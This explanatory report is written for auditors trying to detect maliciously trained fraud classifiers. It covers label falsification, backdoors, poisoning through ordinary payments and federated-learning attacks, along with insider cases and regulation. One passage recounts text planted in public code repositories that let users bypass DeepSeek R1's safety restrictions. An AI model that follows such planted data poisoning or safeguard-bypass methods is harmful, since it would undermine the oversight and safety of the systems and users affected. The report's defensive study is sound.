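# How an auditor could detect a maliciously trained fraud-detection model

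## How a fraud classifier is trained, and what it means for one to be tampered with

A fraud classifier is a model that gives each payment or insurance claim a fraud score. The bank, insurer or online shop that runs it compares the score with a threshold, then approves the payment or claim, sends it to an analyst or blocks it. A training program derives the classifier's rules from past records, each of which has a recorded label of "fraud" or "legitimate".

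Anyone who can alter the records, the program or the finished model can make the classifier miss frauds of their choosing, often with no visible effect on its overall accuracy. An auditor first needs to know how the system works without tampering, because untampered systems also have wrong labels and blind spots.

### The path of one payment

When a cardholder makes a 240-euro payment to an online electronics shop, the request arrives with a few raw fields, such as the cardholder, merchant, amount, date and time. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe what happens next in a system modelled on their industrial partner's. The terminal checks the card's status, balance and spending limit. Blocking rules, which investigators write as if-then statements, refuse requests that look clearly fraudulent. The bank authorises the rest, and then further rules and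 the classifier score them. Investigators check the highest-scoring cases.

Other systems score payments earlier. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the online marketplace eBay that can block a payment at either of two checkpoints, one before authorisation and one after.

The raw fields alone reveal little, since spending 240 euros on electronics is routine for one customer and odd for another. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection* calls it "close to impossible" to separate fraud from genuine payments using only raw information. Systems therefore add aggregated features computed from the customer's history, such as average weekly spending, the number of payments that day and the location of the last purchase. *The Importance of Future Information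 in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the total spent in the same country within the last 24 hours.

A fraudster can directly set only the raw fields of a payment. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues) points out that to change an aggregated feature, he has to find a sequence of payments that produces the value he wants. Auditors face the same constraint when they make up test payments, because each one needs a believable history.

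The classifier turns all these values into a score *S*, here between 0 and 1. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, writes the decision with two thresholds, a lower one λ_L and a higher one λ_H:

- approve if *S* ≤ λ_L
- review if λ_L < *S* < λ_H
- block if *S* ≥ λ_H

The thresholds are a business choice and can change while the model stays the same. The system in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026), for example, has a single threshold based on an allowed false-alarm rate. The operator re-estimates the threshold from recent scores to maintain that rate as traffic changes. The same payment with the same score may therefore pass one month and fail the next.

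### Where labels come from

Suppose the bank approves the 240 euros. The payment can then get its label in three ways:

- An investigator contacts the cardholder and records the answer. Investigators have time for only a small fraction of payments.
- The cardholder notices the payment and disputes it, which may lead to a chargeback (a forced refund through the card network).
- Nobody complains. After a set period, for instance a month, the bank records the payment as legitimate by default.

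Most labels in the training data are defaults, so "legitimate" usually means that nobody objected to the transaction in time. Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues (2021) note in *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model* that some frauds stay mislabelled until someone discovers them much later, and that others are never discovered and so keep the wrong label permanently.

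Fraud labels also arrive late. Nguyen and colleagues found that the operator of a live system had blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most blocks came within a week to ten days, and some cardholders took weeks to report a fraud. According to *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a study of payment-risk models, chargebacks can take months.

Customers and fraudsters change their habits while labels are still arriving, so operators retrain before they have every label. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe a system that is retrained every day on two sets of records: a small, recent set that investigators have just checked, and a much larger, older set whose dispute period has run out. The recent set is a skewed sample because investigators saw only the payments that the previous classifier selected. To address this, the researchers trained a separate classifier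 on each set and averaged the two scores. The classifier's past decisions still affect part of its future training data, and a later section explains how an attacker can exploit this.

### Payments that never get a label

Now suppose the bank had automatically blocked the 240-euro payment. No money would have moved, so the cardholder would have had nothing to dispute and there would have been no chargeback. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), a study using payments data from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, describes the resulting imbalance: missed frauds show up later among settled payments, but blocking a legitimate payment prevents the bank from seeing how it would have turned out.

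The training data that Qu and colleagues used at eBay held about 2.06 million approved payments with labels and 3.91 million blocked ones without. A model trained only on approved payments learns from a narrower and safer set of payments than it will have to judge. The eBay team therefore included the blocked payments in training and used the newest risk model's score as evidence of whether they were fraudulent. This improved precision on later months, but it relies on a model's estimate for those payments instead of a known outcome. If the estimate is wrong for some group of them, no chargeback will correct it.

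*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes the effects of late labels from those of missing labels. If the delay does not depend on the model's decision or the true answer, a performance estimate is merely out of date. If the decision or the answer affects which labels arrive, the estimate is biased, and waiting longer does not correct it.

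One remedy is to check a random sample of payments, whatever their score. Deng bases an approval procedure on such random audits. Deng also proves that, without some assumption about labels that have not yet arrived, the same records are compatible with an automated group that contains no errors and with one that contains only errors. This limit applies to recent payments when an auditor reads only the bank's existing labels.

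### Rare fraud, precision and recall

Fraud is rare, making up about 0.2% of payments in the data of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, reports that fraud made up 0.033% of card payments and 0.001% of credit transfers by value in the EU and European Economic Area in 2024. This rarity, which researchers call class imbalance, makes accuracy (the share of payments that the model judges correctly) close to useless as a measure of performance. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues give the standard example of a model that approves every payment when 3% are fraudulent, which makes it 97% accurate even though it catches no fraud.

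Two other measures leave out the mass of correctly approved payments:

- **Precision** = frauds flagged ÷ all payments flagged
- **Recall** = frauds flagged ÷ all frauds

*Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a European retail bank that scores 4.2 million card payments a day, 0.08% of them fraudulent. The bank's model has a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.83. If those rates hold in live traffic, the model flags about 2,790 of the 3,360 frauds each day, misses about 570, and raises about 1,140 false alarms. Its accuracy is then 99.96%, compared with 99.92% for a model that approved every payment.

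Banks estimate such figures on records held back from training. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not against false labels, because the held-back records get their labels from the same sources. If a bank has recorded a fraud as legitimate, the test counts the model's approval of it as correct.

### Gradient-boosted trees

Many production systems use gradient-boosted trees, usually alongside hand-written rules. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) names the software packages XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost as common in the industry because they are fast and perform well. Gradient-boosted trees also work on insurance claims, and *TNF based Spectral Embedding for Effective Application of Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2026) applies several versions of them to car insurance.

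A decision tree is a series of if-then questions about a record: is the amount above 200 euros, is the merchant abroad, were there more than three payments today? Each path through the questions ends in a leaf, and each leaf holds a number. One small tree is a poor judge of fraud, so the training program builds many of them in sequence:

1. It gives every record the same starting value.
2. For each record it computes the current error, which is the label (1 for fraud, 0 for legitimate) minus the fraud probability that the model gives so far.
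3. It builds a small tree that groups records with similar errors, and puts a correcting number in each leaf.
4. It adds a fraction of that number to the value of every record in the leaf, and returns to step 2.

After *M* rounds the model's total for a payment *x*, and the fraud probability that follows from it, are

*F*(*x*) = *F*₀ + η [*f*₁(*x*) + … + *f*_M(*x*)],  *p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*F*(*x*)))

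where *F*₀ is the starting value, *f*₁ to *f*_M are the outputs of the trees and η, the learning rate, is the fraction from step 4. A total of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%, and a total of −2 to one of 12%. So if a few leaves together take 4 off the total for one narrow combination of field values, payments with that combination drop from 88% to 12%, and no other payment changes its score at all.

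The model in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), for example, has 300 trees, each at most six questions deep. It was trained with a learning rate of 0.1 and a fixed random seed (the number that determines any random choices during training). A tree of that depth has up to 64 leaves, so the model has up to 19,200. A person can read any one tree, but the score depends on the sum of the outputs of all 300.

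The same model handles class imbalance by weighting each fraud by the number of legitimate records per fraud, which would be about 500 in data with 0.2% fraud. False labels on frauds therefore have a disproportionate effect, because each one removes a heavily weighted example of fraud from the training data.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by adding or altering records in its training data. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from evasion, in which a fraudster designs a payment to get past a model without changing the model itself. Evasion is an everyday problem for fraud departments, but it is not tampering in the sense used here.

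A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give a chosen output whenever a certain pattern is present, while leaving its other behaviour nearly unchanged. The pattern is called the trigger (Lunghi and colleagues call it a key). In payment data, it would be a combination of field values, such as a merchant category and a range of amounts. Poisoning is one way to create a backdoor, but someone with access to the model file could also add one directly, without changing any training records. Poisoning may also create no backdoor and only shift the general boundary between what the model passes and what it flags.

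Researchers usually judge a backdoor by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on records without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of records with the trigger that get the attacker's chosen output. Neither helps an auditor much as it stands. When fraud is rare, a model can have high clean accuracy while missing most fraud, so recall on records without the trigger is more informative. Only someone who knows the trigger can compute the attack success rate, and the researchers know it because they planted it.

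The exempted region is the set of payments or claims that a tampered model wrongly passes, whether or not anyone designed a trigger pattern to define it. If an employee relabels one merchant's frauds as legitimate, the model may learn to pass payments that resemble that merchant's, and the training program will determine the region's exact boundaries.

Lunghi and colleagues doubt that poisoning is realistic in this field. They argue that outsiders generally cannot reach the training set, and that even many fraudsters working together would struggle to add enough payments to affect it. Paladini and colleagues agree that outsiders cannot choose labels, because the bank assigns them, but in simulations on bank data they poisoned models with frauds that the system had passed as legitimate. Both papers are about outside fraudsters, so their findings don't cover staff and suppliers who handle the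 data, the code or the model, whom the next section discusses.

### Four questions for an auditor

"Did the model learn what fraud is?" is too broad a question to test. It breaks down into four narrower ones:

1. **Are the labels true?** A payment labelled "legitimate" may be a fraud that nobody reported, or one that somebody relabelled on purpose.
2. **Did the bank run the stated procedure on the stated data?** Someone may have dropped records, changed the weights or edited the training code.
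3. **Does the model contain an exemption that nobody approved?** This concerns what the finished model does, however it came to do it.
4. **Is the deployed model the audited one?** Someone may have swapped the file after the audit, or the bank may simply have retrained since.

Whether the labels are true, whether the bank followed its training procedure, and whether the model has a blind spot are largely independent questions. If a bank follows its procedure exactly but uses falsified labels, it will get a model that exempts some fraud from detection, and anyone who repeats the training will get the same exemption. A model trained with a sound procedure on true labels can still have a blind spot if the data held too few frauds of one kind.

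The third question includes the word "approved" because some exemptions are legitimate. For example, the system of Tan and colleagues has a readable release rule that, after a check against past outcomes, lets through certain payments the model would have blocked. That rule and the thresholds are outside the model, so the question about deployment has to cover them too. If a bank retrains its model every day, an audit of one day's model does not by itself show that the next day's has not been tampered with.

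### The running example

The following sections use one example with invented numbers. A bank handles 100 million payments a year, of which 100,000 are fraudulent. Its classifier is a set of gradient-boosted trees with a recall of 80%. Someone has planted an exemption in it for payments that fit a certain pattern. Of the 2,000 payments a year that the exemption covers, 200 are fraudulent and the rest are ordinary payments that happen to fit the pattern. The auditor does not know whether an exemption exists or what pattern it would cover.

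## Who can tamper, and what an auditor is allowed to see

Many people can affect a fraud classifier between the collection of the first payment records and the model's deployment. An outside fraudster can influence it only by making payments and filing complaints, but an engineer with write access to the model file can change any decision the model makes. Auditors' access varies just as widely. One may only be able to submit test payments, while another can retrain the model from the original records.

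### Entry points along the pipeline

| Who | What they can change | Where traces may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and outside fraudsters | Payments, and whether anyone disputes them | Payment and dispute histories |
| Investigators, claims handlers, branch staff | Labels, customer records, blocking rules | Case files and their edit histories |
| Data engineers | Which records reach training, how the code computes features | Database queries, feature code, record counts |
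| Data scientists | Training code, weights, seeds, test data | Code history, logs of training runs |
| Platform engineers | The model file, thresholds, releases | Release logs, stored copies of the file |
| Vendors | Whole models, bought-in scores, pretrained components | Mostly the vendor's own systems |
| Consortium members | Their contributions to a shared model | The coordinator's record of contributions |

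Outsiders have some influence on labels, since an undisputed payment normally counts as legitimate. A fraudster who opened an account under a false identity will not dispute his own payments. The next section explains what a model learns from such records.

Outsiders have supplied false labels to Gmail's spam filter on a large scale. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that spammers had tried to mislead the filter by reporting masses of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Clicking "not spam" takes almost no effort, but to plant a false "legitimate" label in payment data, a fraudster has to get a payment past the existing controls.

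Investigators and claims handlers can falsify a label by closing a fraud case as genuine. In the running example, the exempted pattern covers 200 frauds a year. Someone who relabelled all of them would alter about four case files a week, at a bank whose model correctly flags about 80,000 frauds a year. Investigators' labels can also affect a model more than their number suggests, as in the system of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, which trains one of its two classifiers only on those labels. Claims handlers may also enter the damage description and repair estimate, so they can influence a claim's features as well as its label.

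Data engineers decide which records reach the training program. A filter that drops one merchant's chargebacks removes frauds from training without changing any label. An engineer could also alter the code that computes a feature, for instance so that the count of recent payments is zero for certain accounts. If the engineer changes only the live system, the model file and the training data will show no tampering, but the bank will still approve the fraudulent payments.

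Data scientists control the training code, the weights and the choice of test records. They can also exploit the random seed. Models trained on the same data with different seeds can classify borderline payments differently, so a data scientist could train 50 models and release the one that approves the payments he cares about. The record of that run would be correct, and an auditor could detect the selection only from a log of the other 49.

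Platform engineers, who put models into service, can bypass training by editing or replacing the model file. They may also control the thresholds. A higher threshold for one merchant category would exempt many of its payments without any change to the model.

A vendor may supply a whole model, a ready-made score such as the riskiness of a device, or a pretrained component that turns claim photos or text into numbers for the insurer's own model. The vendor's staff then have the same opportunities to tamper as the insurer's staff, but the insurer cannot see what they do. Outsiders may also be able to reach the vendor's data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on the most advanced general-purpose AI models, describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The developers of DeepSeek R1 trained the language model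 on those repositories, and the text let users bypass the model's safety restrictions. A fraudster could try something similar with any pretrained component whose maker collects public data, but would also have to predict how an insurer's model would use the component's output.

### Members of a joint training scheme

A bank sees only the frauds committed against its own customers. Several banks can learn from each other's cases without exchanging customer records through federated learning, in which each member trains on its own data and shares only changes to the model. In its common form, every round has three steps:

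1. A coordinator sends the current shared model to all members.
2. Each member trains it further on its own records and returns the resulting change in the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its outputs).
3. The coordinator averages the changes and applies the average to the shared model.

If *w* stands for the parameters, Δ_k for the change from member *k*, *n*_k for that member's number of records and *n* for the total, the update is

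*w*_new = *w*_old + Σ_k (*n*_k / *n*) Δ_k

A dishonest member can train on false records or make up its Δ_k. With ten members of equal size, its change counts for one tenth. To move the shared model by a given amount in a single round, it would have to send a change ten times that size, which a simple size check would catch. But ten rounds of ordinary-sized changes in the same direction can move the model just as far, provided the honest members' changes don't cancel the movement.

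*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, covers research on this method of keeping a consistent direction across rounds, as well as attacks that imitate the statistics of honest contributions. An auditor who looks for outliers in each round separately may therefore find nothing, and needs every member's contributions from all rounds.

The survey's seventeen types of attack include three that poison a model directly, and its examples of all three come from federated learning. One type pushes the whole model gradually off course, another alters a few influential parameters, and the remaining one plants a backdoor. The backdoor examples cover two arrangements:

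- In horizontal federated learning, members hold the same fields about different customers. Attackers can distribute a trigger over several contributions, so that no single contribution need contain all of it.
- In vertical federated learning, members hold different fields about the same customers, as when a bank and a phone company cooperate. The attacks listed here are "clean-label", meaning that the poisoned records keep their correct labels. An auditor who verified every label would find no error.

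These results come from research, not from incidents at banks. Zeng and colleagues caution that researchers have tested many defences only on simplified benchmarks, and that proprietary financial data makes results hard to reproduce.

Gradient-boosted trees need a different exchange, because members cannot usefully average their separate trees. In one common method, each member reports the summed errors of its records for each answer to a possible question, such as whether the amount is above 200 euros. The coordinator combines these sums, picks the best question and sets the numbers in the leaves. A leaf's number depends only on the records that land in it, so a small member can have a large local effect. Suppose the other members have 100 payments in a narrow leaf, half of them fraudulent, and one member reports 900 legitimate payments there. The leaf's apparent fraud rate drops from 50%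 to 5%, even if that member supplies only 1% of the consortium's records overall. An auditor can look for this by listing each member's share of the records in each leaf.

Some schemes for training a shared model use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the coordinator compute the total of the members' contributions without seeing any individual contribution. This protects customers' data but also prevents an auditor from tracing a suspicious change to one member. The auditor can still ask the consortium to retrain the model without each member in turn and compare which payments the resulting models pass. Every other member would have to cooperate, and an auditor appointed by one bank usually has no right to see the records of that bank's competitors.

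### Recorded cases

The closest documented parallel to a tampered fraud classifier involves models that forecast share prices. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) summarises the US securities regulator's complaint against Jian Wu, a former employee of the investment firm Two Sigma. The complaint alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 he secretly changed at least fourteen models he had created or helped to create, so that they largely replicated forecasts the firm already had, although he had presented their forecasts as unique. As a result, the firm traded in amounts it had not intended, which cost some clients at least $165 million. Two Sigma later repaid them.

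Prosecutors have brought criminal charges over the same conduct. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that Wu waited until the firm had approved and released his models, then altered their parameters. It also alleges that he had tested them on data that gave a misleading picture of how they would perform, and that when the firm discovered the scheme, he made further changes to hide the earlier ones. He was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the indictment in September 2025, and no court had tested these claims.

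If the allegations are true, a pre-release review of the models could not have found the changes, because Wu made them later. Tests on data he chose would not have helped either. The alleged cover-up is a reason for an auditor to copy the live model, its settings and its logs before telling the team about an inquiry.

The SEC had already issued an order against the firm itself, Two Sigma, in January 2025. It found that the firm had recognised weaknesses in its models by March 2019 but had not addressed them until August 2023, and that it had failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

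The other well-known insider case took place at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and the parties still dispute what happened. As Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*, the company announced in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of a model. The intern worked on the advertising technology team. ByteDance denied that the interference had affected its commercial projects or its large language models, and said that online reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated. It then sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to Insurance Journal (2024), the suit alleged a deliberate attack on the infrastructure for training large language models.

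The former intern gave his account on a podcast in October 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) that he admitted using a program written with GPT to stop or stall a colleague's experiments. He denied wanting the computing power for himself and said he had objected to how the colleague treated others. People involved in the incident describe more damage in a document they compiled. They claim the interference disrupted two projects for four months, one of them a video-generation model of strategic importance to the company.

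The same people also claim that the intern offered colleagues a model to test as the result of his own project, and that it was actually PixArt, a freely available image generator. This allegation bears directly on audits. 凤凰网 found evidence that the named witnesses had worked at ByteDance, which supports the document's authenticity but does not establish that its claims are correct. The lawsuit was on appeal at the time of the report.

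*AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, describes a criminal case in Beijing in which an engineer logged in to a computer cluster that his department had agreed to stop using. His old account still worked, and he used administrator rights to delete another department's files. Maintenance staff noticed after 17 hours, by which time the company had lost 89 terabytes of training material and models. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison. Someone with the same leftover access could have changed a few files instead of deleting them all, and might have gone unnoticed for longer.

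Banerjee and Aarne distinguish model sabotage, which makes a model worse, from model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They expect performance monitoring to catch sabotage fairly easily. The stalled experiments and the deleted files fit their description of sabotage. An exemption in a fraud classifier would be subversion, and it would barely change the bank's usual performance figures. In the running example, the model already misses 20,000 frauds a year, and the exemption adds at most 200.

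None of these cases involved a fraud classifier, and no confirmed case of a sabotaged one is widely known. This absence is weak evidence that such sabotage does not happen, because a case becomes public only if somebody notices the tampering, recognises it as deliberate and reports it outside the company. Suppose, for illustration, that companies discover one tampered model in ten and that one discovery in ten becomes public. Each case of tampering then has a 1% chance of becoming public. With fifty tampered models in use, the probability of no public case would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

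### Four levels of access

The kinds of access below correspond to the four questions from the previous section in different ways.

| Access | Are the labels true? | Did the bank follow its procedure? | Is there an unapproved exemption? | Is the deployed model the audited one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | No answer | No answer | Yes, if a test payment happens to hit it | Differences in output can disprove it |
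| Model file | No answer | No answer | Sometimes | Yes, if the auditor can also read the live file |
| Training data | Partly, with outside evidence | Partly, from missing or altered records | Clues only | No answer |
| Logs and reruns | No answer | Largely | Only if it did not come from the stated data and code | Yes, if the logs cover releases |

An auditor with outputs-only, or black-box, access submits payments and receives a score or just a decision. Scores are more useful because they also reveal changes too small to cross a threshold. An auditor who can enter finished feature values tests the model alone. If the auditor has to submit raw payments, the test also covers the feature code, rules and thresholds, but every test account needs a plausible history. In the running example, only one payment in 50,000 fits the exempted pattern, so random tests of ordinary payments will rarely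 include it.

With the model file (white-box access), the auditor can read every tree and calculate the score for any combination of values without sending anything through the live system. The file may still be hard to interpret without the list of features and the code that computes them, because a tree might only test whether "feature 127" is above 0.4. The auditor should also take the file from the live system, because a copy from the development team may not be the version that scores payments.

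"Training data" can refer to several things. The final table given to the training program contains each record's current label, but not who assigned it or whether it has changed. To look for falsified labels, the auditor needs the edit history, the case files and the records filtered out before training. Banks often remove names and card numbers before sharing data, which protects customers but means the auditor cannot ask cardholders whether a payment was genuine.

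Logs show who started a training run, which data and code it used, and which file it produced. If the auditor can also repeat the run, a mismatch between the new model and the bank's may expose a change made outside the stated procedure. A later section explains how this works and why runs can differ even without tampering. A rerun with falsified labels reproduces their effects, so the auditor still needs to examine the data.

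The order in which an auditor gets these kinds of access varies. A bank that buys its model from a vendor may be able to hand over years of payment records and disputes but have no copy of the model file. A consortium member may have the shared model but only a tenth of the data it was trained on.

### What current rules give auditors

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), dated 17 April, replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that had shaped bank model reviews in the United States for fifteen years. It also replaced a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. Two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued the new guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notifies the banks the OCC supervises and rescinds the OCC's earlier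 guidance.

The regulators expect the new text to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It applies to statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it covers gradient-boosted trees. Its definition of a model excludes simple rule-based software. A hand-written rule that releases certain payments could therefore create the same exemption as a tampered model, and a review that followed the definition strictly would not cover it.

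Under the guidance, validators inside or outside the bank assess a model's design, compare its outputs with real outcomes and monitor it in use. They should have enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Internal auditors generally check whether the bank's model controls are rigorous and whether staff follow them. They do not usually repeat the validators' work, so they may never open the model file.

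The text gives neither group a right to particular files or records. The Federal Reserve and its partners acknowledge that vendors may withhold code, data or methods as proprietary, but still expect banks to understand how a model they buy works and to monitor its results.

The guidance does not address deliberate tampering. Comparing outputs with outcomes, as it describes, would reveal a model that performs badly, but not one trained and tested on falsified labels. The guidance is also non-binding, so failure to follow it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act against illegal, unsafe or unsound practices. Supervisors have much stronger access rights than validators, because federal law allows national bank examiners to examine all of a bank's affairs.

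British expectations are somewhat broader. The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, applies to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. It covers all of these banks' models, including fraud classifiers. The regulator expects the banks to have their models validated independently of the developers, and to satisfy themselves that vendors' models meet the same standards as their own. Banks should also consider applying these controls to complex decision rules that materially affect the business, even if the rules don't count as models. In individual cases, the regulator can also require a report from an outside expert, known as a skilled person, whom the bank's suppliers are legally required to assist.

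In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 entitles external auditors of a company's accounts to see its books and to demand the information they consider necessary for the audit. Their task is to find errors large enough to matter to readers of the accounts. If each of the 200 exempted frauds in the running example were worth 240 euros, the annual loss would be 48,000 euros, far too little to draw attention in a large bank's accounts. A firm hired specifically to examine the classifier can look for smaller errors too, but gets only the access its contract provides.

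The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, regulates the computer systems of banks, insurers and payment firms, among others. Article 9 requires these firms to record, test, approve and verify all changes to their systems in a controlled way. A firm that applied this rule to model parameters could check them against its records for alterations like those alleged at Two Sigma. Under Article 30, contracts with technology suppliers for critical or important functions must give the firm, an auditor it appoints and the supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. These rights could extend to a vendor's model, but DORA has no specific rules on training data or labels.

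Most payment-fraud classifiers fall outside the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover both data poisoning and access for the authorities. Article 15 requires the makers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate training data or pretrained components. Article 74 gives the authorities access to the training data of such systems and, under stricter conditions, to their source code. Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud", and no other entry covers the ordinary screening of card payments. For insurance, the list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, but not the detection of fraudulent claims.

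The bank guidance and DORA generally don't cover online shops that screen their own orders. An auditor of such a shop depends on what the shop agrees to provide and on whether its contract with its fraud-screening vendor allows an inspection.

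## Poisoning through ordinary payments and false labels

A fraudster with no access to a bank's database can still add records to the bank's training data by making payments. If the model approves a fraudulent payment and nobody disputes it in time, the bank records it as legitimate, and the next version of the model trains on it. Employees who handle fraud cases can corrupt the data more directly by recording a known fraud as legitimate.

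### The feedback loop

Suppose a thief has put malware on a customer's computer and can make transfers from her account. She usually makes four transfers a month, averaging 200 euros. He begins with two transfers of 300 euros, and the classifier passes both. Then:

1. The bank adds them to her payment history. Her average for the month rises to 233 euros, so a 500-euro transfer is now about 2.1 times her average, down from 2.5.
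2. At the next retraining, both transfers count as examples of legitimate payments, and the model may give lower scores to similar ones.
3. The thief tries a larger amount. If it passes, the cycle repeats.

The first step changes the model's input features but not the model itself. An auditor who has only the model file won't see this change, because it is in the customer's history.

If the customer complains, the bank corrects the labels, and the same transfers become examples of fraud. The bank makes no such correction when the fraudster opened the account himself under a false identity. He can spend months making small payments to accomplices' shops, and the model may learn from these payments that new accounts with this spending pattern are safe and that those shops have hardly any fraud.

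The loop cannot start until a fraudulent payment gets past the current model, which recent research suggests is feasible. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) trains a program by trial and error to produce card payments that a classifier will pass, and reports success against classifiers built on both real and synthetic data. It studies evasion and does not examine what happens after retraining.

### A simulated two-month attack

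In 2023, Paladini and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano simulated the whole loop with transfers from an Italian bank, about 584,000 from 2012–13 and 471,000 from 2014–15. Experts had inspected both sets, which contained only legitimate transfers. The researchers added artificial frauds until these made up roughly 1% of each set. The later set also included some real frauds from a small extra file, at most 627 of its roughly 4,850 frauds.

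In each run, the attacker controlled the accounts of 30 customers for two months. He tested each planned fraud on his own imitation of the bank's classifier, submitted only those that it passed, and raised the amounts over time. When the bank's classifier flagged one of his transfers, the bank froze that customer's account. The attacker had one of three levels of knowledge:

- **Full:** he had an exact copy of the classifier.
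- **Partial:** he knew its features and retraining schedule, but not its algorithm or training data.
- **None:** he knew only some of the victims' past transfers.

The researchers attacked six classifiers. Logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM) each score a payment with a single weighted sum of its features. The random forest averages many separately trained trees, and XGBoost uses gradient-boosted trees. The other two were a small neural network and a combination of the random forest with a detector of unusual payments. The table shows results with retraining every two weeks. "Limited knowledge" includes attackers with partial or no knowledge, and the ranges cover more and less cautious attackers.

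| Classifier | Victims protected, limited knowledge | Stolen, limited knowledge (thousand euros) | Stolen, full knowledge (thousand euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84–91% | 42–105 | 265–347 |
| Forest plus detector | 83–90% | 47–63 | 213–328 |
| XGBoost | 62–77% | 117–265 | 363–468 |
| Neural network | 54–80% | 218–310 | 461–555 |
| SVM | 57–67% | 187–350 | 836–1,029 |
| Logistic regression | 53–70% | 188–388 | 362–871 |

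An attacker with full knowledge was never detected and took up to 1,029,231 euros. An attacker with limited knowledge took between 41,995 and 388,342 euros on average, although the bank eventually protected 53 to 91% of the victims (the lower figure is 55% in the paper's text). A victim counted as protected once the classifier flagged one fraud, even if earlier frauds had succeeded. In the XGBoost runs, half of the detected frauds came more than about 10 to 14 days into the attack.

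Keeping the features secret did not help much. Against XGBoost, an attacker who knew the features took at most 190,480 euros, less than the 264,530 euros taken by one who did not. The attacker who knew the features consistently took more only against the random forest.

Weekly and two-weekly retraining gave similar results, except when the attacker had full knowledge of the neural network. In that case, he took 728,843 to 913,697 euros under weekly retraining, almost double the amount under two-weekly retraining.

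It is less clear how much of the damage came from retraining. By the paper's rates, only about 55 to 114 frauds entered a set of 476,000 transfers in the limited-knowledge runs, and the researchers did not include a run without retraining for comparison. The attacker may have succeeded mostly because his frauds were well disguised and his victims' histories had shifted. Lunghi and colleagues doubt that outsiders can add enough payments to affect a model, and these small numbers are consistent with that doubt. An auditor who finds a series like this can test whether retraining was necessary by scoring the later frauds, with the same histories, on a model from before the attack. If the old model also passes them, they did not need retraining to get through.

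In a simpler simulation by Zhan and colleagues, summarised in a survey by Zeng and colleagues, an attacker added a few malicious records in each round to the training data of a model that kept learning. The model's error rate was 0.21% in round 5, 0.73% in round 10 and 30% in round 15. The data were artificial and had only two features, so the timing doesn't carry over to a bank. But an auditor who compared each version only with the previous one would have seen little change for the first ten rounds. A later section discusses how to distinguish such slow poisoning from ordinary changes in fraud.

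*Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura's 2021–22 master's thesis, extended the Milan group's work to eight classifiers, including three kinds of gradient-boosted trees. A cautious attacker with full knowledge took from about 975,000 to more than 2.5 million euros from 15 victims through transfers within Italy, but only about 70,000 to 175,000 euros through transfers abroad. When the attacker had partial knowledge, the detection rate never exceeded 50%. The thesis comes from the same university as the earlier work and relies on similar assumptions, so it does not independently confirm the group's findings.

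### Training on simulated frauds

Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence that trains the classifier on stealthy frauds before an attacker tries them. Before each retraining, the bank takes some real, legitimate transfers and changes details that a thief would find hard to imitate, such as the recipient and the internet connection, but keeps the amount and time. If the current classifier passes an altered transfer, the bank labels it as fraud and puts it in the training data in place of the original.

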